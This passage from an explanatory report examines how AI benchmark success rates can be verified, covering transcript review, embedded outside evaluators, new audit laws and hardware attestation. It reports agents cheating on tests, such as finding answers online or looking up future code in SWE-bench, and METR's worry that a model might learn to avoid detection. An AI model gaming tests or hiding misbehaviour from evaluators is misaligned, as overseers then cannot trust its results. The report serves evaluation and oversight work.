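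Developers may also withhold transcripts to protect trade secrets or users' privacy, or to keep test answers from leaking. A transcript of a successful attack may contain instructions for repeating it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks or, if that is impossible, describing the test configuration and the method of review. Public transcripts let outsiders recheck old results when they discover a new problem. For example, after somebody found that agents could look up future versions of the code in SWE-bench, researchers used its public transcripts to assess the effect on the leaderboard.

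Another objection is that the language models used to review transcripts can be unreliable, just like the graders they check. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a particular behaviour in a transcript is easier than completing the task, and that even imperfect review provides information that a grade can't. They also argue that review costs less than further testing, because the reviewing model processes a transcript only a few times. Human checks can be practical too. Reading the 30 transcripts in the sampling example would take about 20 hours if each had 10,000 words.

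Better benchmarks would reduce the need for transcript review, but their designers can't anticipate every shortcut. An agent that finds an unexpected route has still succeeded if the route would also be open outside the test, as when it finds a carelessly stored password on a simulated network. Some people argue that every unexpected route counts as a success, because only the outcome matters.

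## Outside evaluators and proof of what was run

Reviewers can judge only the transcripts they receive. If a developer withheld its worst runs, or tested a different model from the one it sells, those transcripts might still look normal. To detect this, someone outside the developer has to repeat the test or inspect its records, or the developer has to supply technical proof of what it ran.

### What each check can catch

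The table lists five checks on a reported success rate, from the weakest to the strongest.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own description | Missing counts, or an unsuitable rule for counting successes | Anything the developer left out or got wrong |
| Published transcripts | Cheating by the agent, grading errors, refusals counted as failures | Unpublished runs, edited records, a mislabelled model |
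| A rerun by outsiders | An invented or lucky score, or one that depends on a particular scaffold | Faults in the test, which the rerun repeats |
| Evaluation with deep access | Unpublished runs, training on the test's answers | Records the company doesn't show, and changes after the evaluation ends |
| Continuing audit | Later changes to the model, its safeguards or the company's testing | Anything outside the agreed scope |

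Weaker checks are still necessary even when a stronger one has been done. Outsiders who reran τ-bench's airline tasks would have got much the same low scores as everyone else, but Kirgis and colleagues found, by reviewing transcripts, that half the tasks were faulty.

Outsiders also need suitable access to the model, since the public version may refuse dangerous tasks. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*). Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better, a verdict that is more believable from a competitor than from OpenAI. But each company used its own tests, so the exercise didn't confirm or refute any success rate the other had published.

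### When a rerun gives a different success rate

In two cases described earlier, a second test gave a score about ten points below the developer's best figure. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold than in Anthropic's own, and one Terminal-Bench entry scored lower when outside auditors reran part of it with a clean scaffold. The scaffold explains both gaps, but only the original Terminal-Bench score was wrong, because that entry's scaffold contained a shortcut that would not help with new tasks. Anthropic's scaffold is part of a product that customers can use, so the higher score may be the better guide for them.

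Outside evaluations often differ from the developer's in several conditions at once. Suppose a developer reports a 60% success rate, and outsiders get 45% with a different scaffold and a fifth of the token budget. To separate the effects of the two changes, the outsiders can also run the developer's scaffold with the smaller budget and their own scaffold with the full budget.

| | 2 million tokens per run | 10 million tokens per run |
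|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' scaffold | 45% | 48% |
| Developer's scaffold | 57% | 60% |

With these invented results, the scaffold accounts for 12 of the 15 points and the budget for three. If the outsiders copied both the scaffold and the budget and still got only 50%, the other ten points would have to come from something else, such as different tasks, a different version of the model, the developer's choice of which result to publish, or chance. If an agent has a 55% chance at each of forty exercises, two tests with one run per exercise will differ by ten points or more about 40% of the time, even if both are run and reported honestly.

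### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at anywhere from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. OpenAI gave METR more access for this evaluation than the public has. METR could query both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently without the usual safeguards, and could see the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary customers can't. OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold, answered a questionnaire about risks, and told METR about incidents inside the company.

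In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that this review would check for confidential information and not interfere with the conclusions. It says it changed no conclusions because of the review, and that it can freely publish anything based only on information that is now public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

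There is no sign that OpenAI misused this right. The post reports an unusually high rate of detected cheating, which a company protecting its image would have wanted to remove. Still, readers cannot tell when a developer has blocked a conclusion. METR also based its conclusion about the model's capabilities partly on benchmark scores OpenAI shared, so an error in those scores could have affected METR's conclusion.

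METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour fairly easy to spot and took some reassurance from that. If a later model appeared to misbehave less, it might have improved, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an evaluation before release can't tell which, however good the access to the model, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Evaluators inside the companies

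In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that both companies then sought strict control over what these evaluators could publish. The story relies on anonymous sources, and Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, which is a real difficulty because some trade secrets are also evidence about a test. For example, a developer may want to hide how it trained a model, but an evaluator needs to know whether the training included tasks like those in the benchmark.

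Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, are more generous than OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question these in public without revealing what they cover, in which case readers would at least know that something was missing.

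Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers of access and needs approval to publish. Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture, also has commercial ties to Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. These ties give Accenture a business reason to want a favorable assessment, though they don't show that Faculty will be lenient. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

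On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement supports that view, since it offers evaluators only "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use.

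None of these agreements, as the companies have described them, requires an evaluator to check published success rates, but several allow it. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Apollo will assess four claims, including that OpenAI's models do not subvert their developers' intentions in strong evaluations. Because that claim is about test results, Apollo has to consider whether the tests were good enough to support it.

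### What laws and the White House accord require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are annual and begin in 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (a version that predates final passage) covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, though it may restrict copying and note-taking.

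The Illinois audit could cover reported test results, but only indirectly. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that these summaries must be machine-readable to help others verify claims about models. The engrossed text also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both rules are in the section of the law that the auditor checks. An auditor could therefore report a violation after finding that a developer had tested a dangerous ability ten times and summarised only the most reassuring result.

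But the text doesn't tell auditors to rerun a test or examine a grader. It also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a success rate that was wrong because of an unnoticed grading fault probably wouldn't break the rule. The ban on misleading statements also wouldn't cover most of the success rates that developers advertise, because they don't concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A hacking test may be relevant to such a risk, but a customer service score isn't.

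California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire them. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" from 2029 onwards to register with the state. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, and their reports must state what they did not assess and where they lacked access. These disclosures would improve almost any report on an AI evaluation. But a covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so it doesn't cover the company's benchmark scores unless another law requires it.

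The second Californian law deals more directly with evaluation. By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing risks and choosing methods of measurement. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers may still have a reason to take part, because a court hearing a claim for harm must treat an audit under the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

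Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The office may do this when a developer's documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, and it may request access to the model and its source code. It could therefore run its own test and contradict a developer's figure, which the Illinois and Californian laws don't provide for. But the office decides when to evaluate a model, and the Act doesn't require it to check any particular score.

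The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 is less demanding than the Illinois law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), six companies agreed in a one-page document to maintain internal controls, a team that checks those controls, and outside audits or evaluations. A committee of each company's board will oversee the work. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the outside evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, but the accord names no common auditor or single method of testing. A company could meet these terms and still publish an inflated success rate, unless its evaluator counted accurate reporting as one of the controls.

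### Attestation, step by step

Audits require readers to trust the auditor and the records that the company provides. *Attestation* reduces the need for that trust because secure hardware signs a statement that a computation used a particular model, code and data. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a way to use attestation for AI safety tests and built a prototype.

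The secure hardware creates an *enclave*, an area of a computer with encrypted memory. Even the computer's owner should be unable to see or change what happens inside. The method also uses *hashes*, short fingerprints calculated from files. If somebody alters a file, its hash changes.

1. The enclave starts from publicly known software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement containing the key and a hash of the software.
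2. The developer and the auditor check this statement. The developer then encrypts its model so that only the enclave can open it, and the auditor does the same with the test code and questions. Neither can see the other's files.
3. The enclave decrypts the files, calculates their hashes and runs the test in an isolated area, so that malicious code in the model or the test can't interfere with the rest.
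4. The enclave produces one overall result and signs a statement that links it to the hashes of the model, the code and the data.
5. The enclave publishes the signed statement in a public log.
6. When somebody later uses the model, another enclave compares its hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model and its result.

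This procedure would catch a developer that changed the score or released a different model from the one it tested. If Arena and Meta had used it for Llama 4 Maverick, the public version's hash would not have matched the hash of the version on the leaderboard. The procedure also keeps the test questions secret from the developer, so it can't train the model on them. If a developer only publishes transcripts, readers have to trust it on all of these points.

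### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's secure hardware with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and harmful replies. The table compares the enclave with the same number of ordinary processor cores and with a graphics processor, the kind of chip that normally runs language models.

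| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times for the second comparison, but that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the graphics processor.) The enclave was also too slow to test agents at scale. A run of the flag exercise in which an agent wrote 2 million tokens would take nearly 13 days and cost $116 on the enclave, compared with less than three hours and $2.40 on the graphics processor.

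Most of the extra cost comes from using ordinary processors, not from the security. Schnabl and colleagues expect that running a test in an enclave on a suitable graphics processor would cost perhaps five times as much as running it unprotected. But when they wrote, such enclaves could not split a model across several graphics processors, which ruled out models too large for one.

Limited memory also forced the researchers to compress the model, which helps explain why it scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the knowledge test than the full version did on the graphics processor. The signed result therefore applies to the compressed model. The enclave can prove that this model came from a particular full model, but that doesn't prove the two would score alike. The gap could matter more when an agent works on long tasks.

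The signature is only as trustworthy as the hardware. Researchers have already broken the protection of secure processors in several ways. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. A developer could run the same test on secure hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers need to trust only one of them. But this would put the model and the questions in several enclaves, and a thief could steal them by breaking into the weakest one.

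### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof relies on mathematics, so readers don't have to trust a hardware manufacturer. To test a model this way, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer then runs the model on the test questions and produces proofs that those weights gave the answers. Anyone can check the proofs without seeing the weights or running the model again.

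South and colleagues proposed such proofs for evaluations in 2024, but Schnabl and colleagues describe the technique as orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation. It has improved since then, but not enough for large language models. Bicakci (2026) reports in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that researchers have produced proofs for selected neural networks. He finds that models with tens of billions of weights still require a prohibitive amount of computation, and regards the method as a medium- to long-term alternative to secure hardware. Agents make the problem harder because a proof would have to cover every word the model writes over thousands of steps.

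### Faithful runs of bad tests

Both methods prove that a computer ran a particular test, but not that the test was good. Bicakci makes the same point about his own system, which uses a language model to help score research funding applications. Attestation can show that the right model applied the right scoring rules to an unaltered application, but the score may still be unfair.

An attested score could still contain any of the main errors found in reported success rates. An enclave could correctly certify that a do-nothing program scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. It could also certify that a defence stopped every attack in a fixed set, even if an adaptive attacker would have defeated it within twenty tries. If an agent found an answer on the internet, the signed score would count that as a success.

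Attestation gives only a little protection against selective reporting. If the log contained every signed result, readers could see how many times a developer had tested the same model. But a slightly different version of the model has a different hash, so ten versions from one developer would look like ten unrelated models unless the log also recorded who submitted them. When the tasks are public, the developer can also test versions on an ordinary computer and run only the best one in the enclave.

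Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion about tests that countries might run on each other's models. They argue that even if engineers solved the security and authenticity problems, many important properties could remain impossible to verify because the science of evaluation is still in its early stages.

### Live tools and live opponents

Schnabl and colleagues tested a model on fixed questions, and the whole test fitted inside the enclave. An agent in an adversarial test also uses tools and responds to other agents, but the signature covers only the parts that run inside the enclave. A small simulated network could run there too, and its hash would then be part of the signed statement, but a live website or a human attacker would have to stay outside.

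The enclave could instead sign a record of everything that enters and leaves it. Bicakci's design does this on a small scale by storing a hash of the submitted application and a hash of the cleaned text that the model reads. A similar record for an agent would prove which web pages and messages it received. It wouldn't prove that other agents saw the same pages, or that the attacker was skilled and trying to win.

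If the opponent is another company's model, that company would also have to run it in an enclave, and each side would need to verify the other's signature. A hash identifies the opponent but doesn't show how strong it is, so readers would need results from other contests to judge its strength.

The enclave wipes its memory before each user's session so that nothing leaks from one person to the next. This also conflicts with testing adaptive attackers, which improve by remembering earlier attempts, and some agents, which keep notes between tasks. To certify such a test, the signed statement would have to include the stored memory at the start of every run as well as the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both verifiable audits and the verification of dynamic systems among the field's unsolved problems.

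The design can also hinder transcript review because it releases only one overall result, which protects the test questions but hides any cheating. An enclave could encrypt the transcripts for approved reviewers and include the transcripts' hashes in the signed statement. The reviewers could then confirm that nobody had removed or edited a run and check whether each success was genuine.

Until such systems exist, direct access can partly replace them. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. In a contest between live agents, an independent evaluator could choose the opponent, start the runs and keep its own copy of the transcripts. Readers would have to trust the evaluator, so it matters who pays the evaluator and who can stop it from publishing.
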